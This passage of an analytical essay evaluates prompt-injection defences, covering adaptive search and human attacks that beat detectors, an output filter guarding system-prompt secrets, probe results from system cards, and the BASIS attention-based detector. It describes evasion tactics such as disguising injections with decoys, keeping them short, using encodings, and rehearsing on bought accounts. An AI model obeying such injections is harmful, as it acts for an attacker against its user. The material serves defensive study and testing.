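|---|---|---|---|---|---|
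| None | 30% | 100% | 74% | 75% | 96% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% | 47% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% | 69% | 99% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% | 81% | 94% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% | 49% | 64% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% | 75% | 95% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% | 56% | 82% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% | 71% | 84% |

GPT-5 Mini shows most clearly that testing with a fixed attack can make trained resistance look stronger than it is. The fixed attack never worked on it, with or without an added defence, but the search attack beat the undefended model in three-quarters of the scenarios, with a median of 58 attempts where it succeeded. Small differences within a column probably mean little, since results varied a lot between runs of the search.

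### Stacked detectors and human attackers

Nasr and colleagues write that their attacks kept working when they combined several guardrails, and conclude that stacking more detectors doesn't solve the problem. The last column of the table gives some idea of the effect of stacking, since it shows results for a model already trained to resist with one detector added. Adding PIGuard helped most, reducing the search attack's success rate from 96% to 64% and raising the median number of attempts from 37 to 93. Adding PromptGuard barely changed the success rate. The researchers still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

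A smaller experiment in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, in which an independent developer attacked his own detectors, looks more favourable to stacking. One detector matches text to known attacks with a method borrowed from comparing genetic sequences. It caught 19 of 20 attacks at first, but none once the attacker knew its list of equivalent words. Another detector analyses writing style but ignores very short passages, so keeping the injections short cut its detection rate from 100% to zero. The full set of detectors caught all 20 of those short injections, and 14 of them with its trained classifier switched off. But the attacker had targeted only one detector, while Nasr and colleagues' attackers could target the whole system, as a serious attacker would.

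Human attackers did even better than the automated search. In 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. Pooling the results of hundreds of people favours the humans, but the best individual who tried all 29 still succeeded in 75%.

Human competitors eventually beat every challenge, although most of their attempts failed. Only between 0.2% and 1.4% of submissions against GPT-5 Mini succeeded, both in the challenges with PromptGuard, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and in their undefended counterparts. Rates this low would look respectable in a system card.

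The competition is less useful for comparing a model with and without a detector. For five of the six model settings tested with PromptGuard, a larger share of submissions succeeded with the detector than without it. The detector is very unlikely to have helped the attackers, so the difference probably comes from who tried each challenge and how much practice they had.

### Other retests

Earlier in 2025, Qiusi Zhan and colleagues reached a similar result with defences for agents. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching*, they ran adaptive attacks on eight published defences against indirect injection, and each defence failed more than half the time. This makes it less likely that Nasr and colleagues happened to pick weak defences.

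Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, asked whether the defences or the benchmarks needed more work. They built a simple defence called the Sanitizer, which uses a language model to read each tool result alongside the user's request and rewrite it without anything that looks like an injection. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the Sanitizer reduced the attack success rate from 58% to zero, but it also lowered the completion rate for harmless tasks from 83% to 74%. The team took the result as a sign that the benchmark was too easy.

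They then attacked the Sanitizer in three stages, moving to the next only if the previous one failed. They first tried existing AgentDojo attacks, then seven new templates that disguised the injection as trustworthy background information, sometimes beside an obvious decoy for the defence to remove. Finally, a language model that had been told about the defence rewrote the injection up to ten times using feedback. The results cover AgentDojo's messaging tasks. PromptArmor is a rival defence that uses a language model to find and delete injections.

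| | Existing attacks | Added by new templates | Added by adaptive attacker | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitizer | 0% | 12.5% | 17.5% | 30.0% |
| PromptArmor | 8.0% | 64.0% | 3.5% | 75.5% |

PromptArmor's developers had reported that attacks succeeded 0.47% of the time on AgentDojo. Most of its failures here came from the seven fixed templates used against every defence, so a better fixed benchmark would have exposed most of its weakness. More than half of the Sanitizer's failures appeared only under the adaptive attacker. That attacker was limited to ten rewrites, compared with 800 attempts in the search by Nasr and colleagues, so the Sanitizer's failure rate would probably rise above 30% with more attempts.

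Bhagwatkar and colleagues also found that some benchmarks exaggerate the effect of attacks, so a high attack rate on a fixed test can be as misleading as a low one. Agent Security Bench forced the attacker's tool into the set the agent was about to use, then counted its use as a successful injection. When they let the agent choose its own tools, the success rate fell from about 74% to 9%. In some AgentDojo tasks, the injection overwrote information the agent needed, such as the amounts on a bill, so the agent failed the user's task even if it ignored the attacker.

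### An output filter that protected secrets

Deep and colleagues (April 2026) compared nine configurations of a chatbot whose system prompt contained three secrets, including an access token. An automated attacker acted as the chatbot's user, so this was direct injection. It sent ten messages per round for up to 500 rounds, reworking its most successful messages and trying new approaches when it got stuck. Attacker and chatbot both ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off.

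The undefended chatbot revealed everything within ten rounds. Among the single defences, screening the input lasted 39 rounds before a serious leak, telling the chatbot never to reveal credentials lasted 49, and putting delimiters around the user's message lasted 84. Ranking the system prompt above the user's message lasted 247, and repeating the security rules at the end of the prompt lasted 277. Both would have passed a short test. With the rules repeated, the chatbot leaked no more than a fragment of its instructions in 250 attacks.

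Only the two configurations with an output filter withstood the attacks for all 500 rounds. The filter is ordinary code that blocks any reply containing text from the system prompt, and nothing an attacker writes can override it.

The clean record is less impressive than it sounds because the filter and the scoring both checked for exact text from the system prompt, so the filter blocked nearly everything that could have counted as a leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both would have missed a secret the chatbot spelled out one letter at a time or put in a simple code.

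Their results also give some support to layering defences, though the headline finding obscures this. With the filter removed and all the other defences combined, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, and the worst leak scored 0.10. Quoting a complete secret scored 0.30, so no reply did that. Each of those defences had failed alone within 277 rounds, but together they protected the secrets for 500 rounds. This was one run against one attacker, and most of the team works for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing.

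The task was also unusually easy to protect with a fixed rule, because the operator knew the three secrets in advance and no legitimate reply would include them. But Dana's assistant has to send invoices to her accountant, so a filter that blocked every message containing an invoice would stop it from doing its job. A filter on replies also can't stop an agent from deleting a file or making a payment.

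### How far the results apply to current products

The adaptive attacks beat the commercial products Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 Mini and Model Armor. Defenders of trained resistance can still point out that many of the broken defences were small research projects. StruQ's developers were academics, and PromptGuard is a very small classifier. Leading developers now spend far more on training models to resist injection, and they use many more kinds of attack in that training.

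Those models are now out of date, and evidence on their successors is mixed. Deep and colleagues tried their attack on newer models with each developer's safety settings on but no added defence. GPT-5.4 leaked all three secrets within ten rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's worst leak came after 300 rounds. Each model attacked itself, so some of the difference may come from how well each one attacks. In Anthropic's coding tests, where injections came from third parties, the newer version of Shade succeeded in only 19% of its attempts on Claude Sonnet 5 but broke 36 of the 40 scenarios.

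OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra don't settle whether the model's resistance holds against attackers who adapt, because its training and the injection test both relied on the GPT-Red approach. OpenAI discusses its newer internal attackers mainly in relation to jailbreaks, and resistance to jailbreaks may not carry over to injection.

A better objection is that real attackers get fewer tries and less feedback. The search attack could read the model's responses after every attempt. Someone who emails Dana may hear nothing back, and each new email gives her company another chance to notice. If a detector independently flagged each attempt with 5% probability, 58 attempts would have about a 5% chance of all going unnoticed (0.95^58). For 13 attempts, the median against undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, the chance would be about 51%.

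However, anyone who can buy the same assistant can fill a mailbox with invented mail, refine an injection there and send Dana only the finished version. The provider might notice this practice on its servers, but Dana's company wouldn't. If the assistant runs on an open-weight model, the attacker can practise in private. The attacker's copy won't match Dana's mailbox or her company's settings exactly, so the injection may still fail when it reaches her. None of these experiments measured how often that happens, which is probably the most important missing number for an ordinary business.

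### Whether prevention is impossible

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (July 2026) welcomed the model's improved scores but maintained that "preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case". If so, training could make attacks harder but never rule them out. A pseudonymous reader objected that the paper cited for the impossibility claim concerns jailbreaks that users type themselves, and that a different architecture might separate trusted from untrusted text.

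The objection is right about the proof, because a result about jailbreaks concerns what text can make a model output, while injection also depends on where the text came from. The application often knows the source and can act on it without relying on the model. If an agent picks actions from a fixed list and never reads their results, injected text in those results can't influence what it does. So prevention is possible for some systems, but it makes them much less useful.

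The claim is much more plausible for an agent that has to act on what it reads. Suppose Dana's assistant works through a shared to-do list, and a colleague with no authority over her mailbox can add items to the list. If the list doesn't record who wrote each item, the model receives the same tokens whether Dana or the colleague typed "send the invoices to this address". It can't distinguish the two cases, so it will sometimes refuse Dana or obey the colleague. Training can't fix this, but recording who wrote each item would.

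Another reader, Clive Robinson, argued that two parties with shared knowledge can always communicate in a way that a third can't recognise, so no guardrail can catch every injection. This argument is stronger against detectors than against models. An attacker could use an obscure language or code that a large model can interpret but a small detector can't, and the search attack tried several encodings. But the injection works only if the large model also follows the decoded message, and training can make that less likely.

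Neither argument shows how often attacks must succeed. Schneier on Security also notes that developers are getting much better at blocking injection in specific cases. Most operators need a low enough attack success rate in their own case, not a proof that covers every system.

### Measuring what a successful attack costs

A tester would have to vary the attackers' resources to find out whether resistance survives adaptation. Attackers would get full details of the defence and could retrain their automated tools on the model. The tester would record the share of scenarios broken after 50, 100, 200 and more attempts, along with the money and hours spent. If that share levelled off at a low figure for several unrelated methods, including attacks by skilled people, the resistance would be real. If it kept climbing, the resistance would only delay attackers. The test needs more than one method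 because most of Nasr and colleagues' searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 attempts, yet people still broke the scenarios that the search could not.

The developer should not have had access to the attack methods during training, and the tester should report injections separately from jailbreaks. Each defence also needs a limit on false alarms, so that it can't score well by blocking most of the agent's work.

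A separate trial should imitate a real outsider. The attackers would practise on accounts they had bought, then send a single injection to a mailbox they had never seen, protected by settings they didn't know. The tester would record how often it worked and whether the practice or the final message set off an alert. Repeating both trials on each new model would show whether attacks are becoming more expensive. An operator could then compare the price of a successful injection with what a thief would gain, which is very little for Dana's lunch orders but could be millions for a company's payment system.

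## What a detector adds to a model that already resists

Even if a skilled attacker can eventually beat a resistant model, a detector might stop some of the attacks that the model would follow. The best public evidence comes from Anthropic, which tested the same models with and without its detectors. In coding, the detectors usually stopped about 70% of the attacks that succeeded without them. In computer use, their effect was weaker and less certain. In the browser, the detectors and other safeguards together stopped nearly all of the attacks that had succeeded without them.

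### Coding and computer use

The table shows results from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, where "probes" are detectors that scan tool results. All models had thinking on. Each cell shows the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios with at least one success in 200 attempts.

| Test | Model | Without probes | With probes | Successful attempts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
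| Coding | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 2.09% (15 of 40) | 70% |
| Coding | Opus 5 | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.18% (4 of 40) | 68% |
| Coding | Sonnet 5 | 0.31% (7 of 40) | 0.09% (5 of 40) | 71% |
| Coding | Mythos 5 | 0.45% (8 of 40) | 0.41% (11 of 40) | 9% |
| Computer use | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 5.11% (8 of 14) | 28% |
| Computer use | Opus 5 | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) | 54% |
| Computer use | Sonnet 5 | 2.25% (4 of 14) | 1.46% (4 of 14) | 35% |
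| Computer use | Mythos 5 | 0.82% (4 of 14) | 0.46% (3 of 14) | 44% |

In coding, the probes stopped about the same proportion of attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against Opus 5 as against Opus 4.8. Because Opus 5 was much more resistant to begin with, the probes prevented only about four successes per 1,000 attempts against it, compared with about 49 against Opus 4.8.

Probes helped Mythos 5 much less than they helped the other models. About 36 of 8,000 attacks in coding tasks succeeded without probes, and about 33 succeeded with them. If the probes had worked as well as they did for the other models, only about 11 would have succeeded. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference.

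The probes also help less against an attacker who keeps trying. They cut successful attempts against Opus 4.8 by 70%, but the share of coding scenarios that the attacker broke within 200 attempts fell only from 57.5% to 37.5%. Suppose an attack on one scenario works 5% of the time, and a detector cuts this to 1.5%. If attempts are independent, an attacker with 200 tries still has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The results for an older model, Sonnet 4.6, were similar with thinking off. According to Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8, safeguards reduced the share of attempts that succeeded against Sonnet 4.6 from 45.26% to 8.70%, but the attacker broke all 40 scenarios with or without them.

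In computer use, the apparent gain for Opus 5 may be chance. In a second set of runs, which the Opus 5 card lists as having thinking off, the attack success rate rose from 0.39% without probes to 0.43% with them, a difference of one success in 2,800 attempts. Across both sets, 26 of 5,600 attempts succeeded without probes and 19 of 5,600 succeeded with them. All the successes in each set came from a single scenario, so there is too little evidence to tell whether the probes helped.

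Results for earlier models are mixed. The Opus 4.8 card compares four models in computer use, each with thinking on and off. In five of the eight comparisons, the attacker broke more scenarios with safeguards than without them, and in none did the attacker break fewer. The detectors probably didn't help the attacker. For Opus 4.8, the increase came from one scenario in which a single attempt out of 200 succeeded with safeguards and none did without them. VentureBeat reports a benefit for an older model, Opus 4.6, with safeguards reducing the share of scenarios broken within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

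### The zero in the browser

Without safeguards, attacks on Opus 5 in the browser test succeeded in 3.70% of attempts and in 11 of 129 scenarios. With auto mode on, none succeeded. Auto mode combines the probes with a classifier that checks the model's actions, so this result doesn't show that the detector alone stopped the attacks.

The Decoder's headline suggested that Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection, but its article explained that the score of zero applied only with auto mode on. Mythos 5 also scored zero with auto mode on, though it followed 29.7% of the injections without it. The shared score therefore reveals very little about how well either model resists injections on its own.

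Anthropic hasn't published a browser result for Opus 5 with the probes alone, but results for Opus 4.8 give some idea of what each layer contributes. In the Opus 4.8 system card, safeguards reduced the rate of successful attempts from 31.5% to 0.5%. Probes probably account for most of that reduction, because the card describes them as the default safeguard in most of Anthropic's agent products. In the later test with full auto mode, the rate was 0.08%, or one success in 1,290 attempts instead of six or seven. This suggests that the probes stopped most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded and the action check caught most of the rest. The split is uncertain because the numbers are small and Anthropic may have changed the probes between the tests.

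The result for Opus 5 is also what one would expect if auto mode worked no better for it than for Opus 4.8. Auto mode let through one of the roughly 406 attacks that would have succeeded against Opus 4.8. Only about 48 attacks succeeded against unprotected Opus 5, so at the same rate auto mode would have let through an average of about 0.1 attacks.

Anthropic ran this test in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. Cowork always uses the probes, even when auto mode is off, so the unprotected rate doesn't describe what customers face.

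### Better detectors for the same models

How much a detector adds also depends on how good it is. In November 2025, Anthropic tested four models in its Chrome extension with no safeguards, with the safeguards from the extension's first release, and with improved ones. The attacker combined known techniques and had 100 attempts per environment.

| Model | No safeguards | Old safeguards | Improved safeguards |
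|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |

An operator who had seen only the old safeguards' results could reasonably have decided that Opus 4.5 didn't need a detector. With a few thousand attempts in each test, the difference between 8.0% and 7.6% could be chance. The improved safeguards then cut successful attacks on the same model by more than four-fifths. So when a detector makes little difference, the reason may be only that the detector is poor.

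Anthropic improved both the classifiers and how the system adjusts the model's behaviour after they flag something. A detector that only adds a warning depends on the model to act on it, so part of the gain may have come from better warnings.

### Whether the model and the detector fail together

Anthropic claims in the Opus 5 card that auto mode's "two layers fail independently". If that were strictly true, an operator could multiply the layers' failure rates to get the rate at which both fail. The same would apply to a model and a detector whose failures were independent. If the model follows 0.5% of injections and the detector misses 10%, both would fail on 0.05%, or 50 in every 100,000 attacks.

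The general formula is

P(both fail) = P(model follows) × P(detector misses, given that the model follows)

The last term is the detector's miss rate on the attacks that would beat the model. It equals the detector's overall miss rate only if the detector's failures are independent of the model's. In the invented example below, experts wrote a few of the attacks and the rest are crude.

| | Crude attacks | Expert attacks | All attacks |
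|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 99,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Model follows | 0.1% (99) | 40% (400) | 0.5% (499) |
| Detector misses | 9.2% (9,108) | 90% (900) | 10% (10,008) |
| Both fail | 9 | 360 | 369 |

The overall rates are still 0.5% and 10%, but both defences fail on 369 attacks, more than seven times the 50 expected from multiplying the rates. The failures are independent within each group, but they coincide more often overall because expert attacks are harder for both the model and the detector.

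Anthropic doesn't publish how often its probes miss attacks that the model resists, so outsiders can't directly test whether the two layers fail independently. The coding results allow an indirect check. If the attacks that beat stronger models were also the ones that evade the probes, the probes would stop a smaller share of otherwise successful attacks as models improved. Mythos 5 fits that pattern, but Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 show no sign of it, with the probes stopping about 70% for each. However, all these attacks came from one automated attacker that had trained on earlier models, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the probes were on during that training. Attackers who practise against both layers would look for text that beats both.

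The probes could also share weaknesses with the model because they depend on its internals. In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic describes them as "lightweight detectors trained on internal model representations". If the model represents an injected instruction as an ordinary part of the user's task, a probe reading that representation may also miss the injection.

One reported attack beat both of auto mode's layers. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that a test commissioned by Anthropic found a 0.00% attack success rate for Claude Code with auto mode, and that the researcher Johann Rehberger then succeeded roughly 60 to 80% of the time in a small sample. That sample can't give a reliable rate for other attacks, but it shows that operators can't treat 0.00% as the chance that both layers fail.

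### Accuracy on unfamiliar text

A new kind of attack could defeat both defences, because neither the model nor the detector has trained on anything like it. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) of the security company Zenity measured how much accuracy detectors lose on unfamiliar data. He collected 18 public datasets with about 105,000 texts, including injections, jailbreaks, harmful requests and harmless material. He trained activation probes on four open-weight models to tell malicious texts from harmless ones.

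Researchers usually test such a probe by splitting the texts at random, training on four-fifths and testing on the rest, so the test texts come from the same datasets as the training texts. Fomin also left out one dataset at a time, training probes on the others and testing them on the one left out. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC fell from 0.996 with the usual test to 0.912. Across the four models, the drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 percentage points.

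Part of the problem may be that the datasets are easy to tell apart. Six contained only malicious text and five only harmless text, so a probe could score well by recognising which dataset a text came from. A separate classifier using the model's internals identified the dataset 96.6% of the time. Fomin doesn't claim that such shortcuts explain the whole drop. Removing the ones he identified barely changed the scores, and seven standard remedies failed to close the gap.

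One of the harmless datasets consists of emails from the energy company Enron, which are probably closer to Dana's mail than most test data. The probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of the Enron emails it was tested on when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it included none. These figures come from different samples, but they suggest that a detector with a low published false-positive rate could wrongly flag more than one in six of a new customer's emails.

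Fomin also compared several detectors on indirect injections. He tested his own probe only on datasets left out of its training.

| Detector | Indirect injections caught | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 | 37.3% | 0.4% |
| Protect AI | 8% | 4.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | 7.1% | 4.4% |
| Fomin's probe, default threshold | 66.7% | 6.8% |
| Fomin's probe, higher threshold | 53.1% | 3.7% |

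The judge caught between 11% and 93% of indirect injections, depending on which of four versions of its prompt it used. With the version that caught 93%, it also flagged 91.1% of harmless emails in one dataset. These tests all used fixed attacks, so attackers who adapt would probably do better.

### False alarms for each attack prevented

As a model becomes more resistant, its detector prevents fewer attacks but raises just as many false alarms. Suppose an agent reads a million tool results, ten of which contain injections. Its detector catches 90% of injections and flags 0.5% of harmless results. The table assumes that the detector catches the same share of attacks whether or not the model would follow them.

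| | Model resists 70% | Model resists 99.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Injections in a million tool results | 10 | 10 |
| Injections the model would follow | 3 | 0.05 |
| Attacks the detector prevents | 2.7 | 0.045 |
| False alarms | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| False alarms per attack prevented | about 1,850 | about 111,000 |

The detector flags nine real injections along with 5,000 harmless results, so about one alarm in 560 is real. Nearly all nine injections would have failed anyway against the more resistant model, so the detector prevents one attack per 22 million tool results. If each false alarm costs 50 cents of someone's time, preventing that attack costs about $56,000.

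These estimates depend heavily on their assumptions. If attackers are targeting the company and 1,000 of the million results contain injections, the detector prevents 4.5 attacks and raises about 1,100 false alarms for each one. If there are still only ten injections but the detector flags 17.4% of harmless results, as Fomin's probe did with Enron emails, it raises 174,000 false alarms per million results. The detector also prevents fewer attacks if it tends to miss the ones the model would follow. In the example with crude and expert attacks, it missed only 10% of all attacks but 74% of those the model would follow. With ten injections per million results, such a detector would prevent only 0.013 attacks.

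How much harm a false alarm does also depends on whether the application blocks the text or only adds a warning, and developers have to weigh that harm against missed attacks. With safeguards on, attacks in Anthropic's coding test succeeded 2.09% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.43% against the older Opus 4.7. Anthropic believed the newer model still offered a better trade-off between robustness and false positives. But it didn't publish a false-positive rate with these results, so outsiders can't work out how many false alarms its probes raise for each attack they prevent.

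Detectors also add delay. At 92 milliseconds per passage, the larger PromptGuard 2 would add about 26 hours over a million passages, and a language model that takes one second per check would add about 278 hours. A probe that uses numbers the protected model has already computed adds very little delay.

### Injections that are present but ineffective

Most detectors look for any injection, whether or not the model would follow it. *BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, August 2026) argues that blocking every injection is wasteful when the model would have ignored most of them and finished the user's task. It proposes a new measure, the share of resisted injections that a defence blocks anyway. The ordinary false-positive rate leaves these out because it counts only clean inputs.

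Their system, BASIS, uses the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the processing of the current one. A model has many attention heads, each of which spreads a total weight of 1 over the tokens so far. BASIS takes the weights at the last token of the input, before the model starts to answer. For each head it calculates

ρ = S_ins / (S_ins + S_data + ε)

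Here S_ins is the total weight on the developer's instructions, S_data is the total weight on the outside text, and ε is a tiny number to prevent division by zero. If a head puts 0.3 of its weight on the instruction to summarise, 0.1 on the caterer's email and the rest on role markers, ρ is 0.75. If an injection in the email reverses the first two weights, ρ falls to 0.25.

BASIS feeds the ratios from all the heads into two small linear classifiers. The existence probe estimates whether an injection is present and is trained on both clean and attacked inputs. The breach probe estimates whether the model will follow the injection. It is trained only on attacked inputs, which the researchers labelled by letting the model answer and checking whether it followed the injection. BASIS blocks an input only if both scores are above their thresholds.

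Qin and colleagues tested BASIS on six open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters. In one test, Qwen3-8B had to judge the sentiment of texts containing 500 injections. With the simplest prompt, the model resisted 322 of them. PromptGuard blocked all 322, Protect AI's detector blocked 88.8%, and BASIS blocked 12.4%. Eight of the 500 injections (1.6%) got past BASIS and succeeded. With the two strongest prompts, which repeated the task and added explicit safety instructions, the model resisted all 500 injections, so no blocking was needed. PromptGuard still blocked all 500, while BASIS blocked at most 0.2%.

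Across all six models and four tasks, BASIS blocked 93.2% of the injections that the model would have followed and 18.4% of those that the model would have resisted. It did worst on translation, where it blocked 30.7% of the resisted injections. A single probe trained to predict successful attacks did almost as well as the pair of probes, so most of the benefit comes from predicting what the model will do. BASIS was weaker against an attacker who could see the breach probe's score, and 24% of attacks succeeded in the hardest of these tests.

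A model's internals can contain a clear sign of an injection even when the model obeys it, so a detector that reads them need not share the model's mistakes. The existence probe reliably detected injections that the model went on to follow, and the two probes relied on largely different attention heads. However, the existence probe's perfect scores came from the same set of tasks it trained on, so they may not hold on unfamiliar data.

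A known-answer test run on the protected model can detect injections only if that model is vulnerable to them. Qin and colleagues ran such a test, in which the model had to repeat a secret key despite any injection. The Qwen3 models kept repeating the key even when attacked, so the test couldn't distinguish attacked texts from clean ones. It worked well on Gemma2-2B, which was easier to hijack. DataSentinel avoids this problem by running the test on a separate model.

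BASIS adds almost no computing time, but an operator needs access to the model's attention weights and has to train new probes for each model. Training them would be harder for a very resistant model. If the model follows 0.5% of injections, the operator would need about 10,000 attacks to collect 50 successful ones for training. The tests also covered only single-step text tasks, so they don't show whether BASIS could predict what an agent will do several tool calls later.

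An operator could still use both scores, blocking the injections that BASIS predicts will succeed and recording the others. Staff would learn of attempted attacks without interrupting users whose agents would have ignored the injections.

### Measurements that would show a detector to be redundant

A tester would need to give the same attacks to the model and the detector separately, then record whether the model resists each attack and whether the detector flags it. This gives four possible outcomes for each attack.

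| | Model resists | Model follows |
|---|---|---|
| Detector flags it | Staff get an alert, but the attack would have failed anyway | The detector can prevent a successful attack |
| Detector misses it | The attack fails | The attack succeeds |

A detector prevents no additional attacks if it never flags one that the model would follow. This can happen because the model resists everything. In the coding test in the Opus 4.8 card, none of 8,000 attempts succeeded against Claude Mythos Preview with thinking on, so a detector could not have lowered that attacker's success rate. It can also happen because the detector misses every attack that beats the model, which leaves the operator exposed and in need of a better detector or another safeguard. Comparing success rates with and without the detector may not distinguish these cases, so testers should publish how many attacks the model followed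 and resisted, with each count split by whether the detector flagged them.

Random attacks are an inefficient way to test a detector for a very resistant model, since almost all of them fail against the model. It would be better to test the detector on attacks that have already succeeded, preferably from many scenarios and attackers. If the detector missed all of 100 independent examples, the tester could be 95% confident that it catches fewer than about 3% of such attacks. The 15 successful attacks on Opus 5 in the first computer-use test are much weaker evidence because they all came from one scenario.

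Attackers should also get the same time and number of attempts against the model with and without its detector. A detector might stop most of the attempts that would have succeeded without reducing the number of scenarios that a persistent attacker can break, as happened with Sonnet 4.6. Counting the attempts before the first success would show whether the detector at least forces attackers to try more times.

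If the product also has an action check, the tester needs to compare four versions of the system: the model alone, with the detector, with the action check, and with both. The detector might prevent many attacks when used without the action check, but none that the action check would have missed. For Opus 5 in the browser, Anthropic has published results only for the model alone and the model with both.

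Some of the attacks should come from sources that neither the model's developer nor the detector's developer used in training. The harmless material should come from the operator's own work, because false-positive rates on public datasets may not carry over. The tester should also report the delay the detector adds and how many ordinary tasks the agent finishes with the detector on and off.

An operator can measure a detector's false alarms on its own by running it over stored tool results and checking a sample of what it flags. For a closed model, the operator needs the developer's help to measure how many attacks the built-in probes prevent, because customers usually can't switch those probes off.
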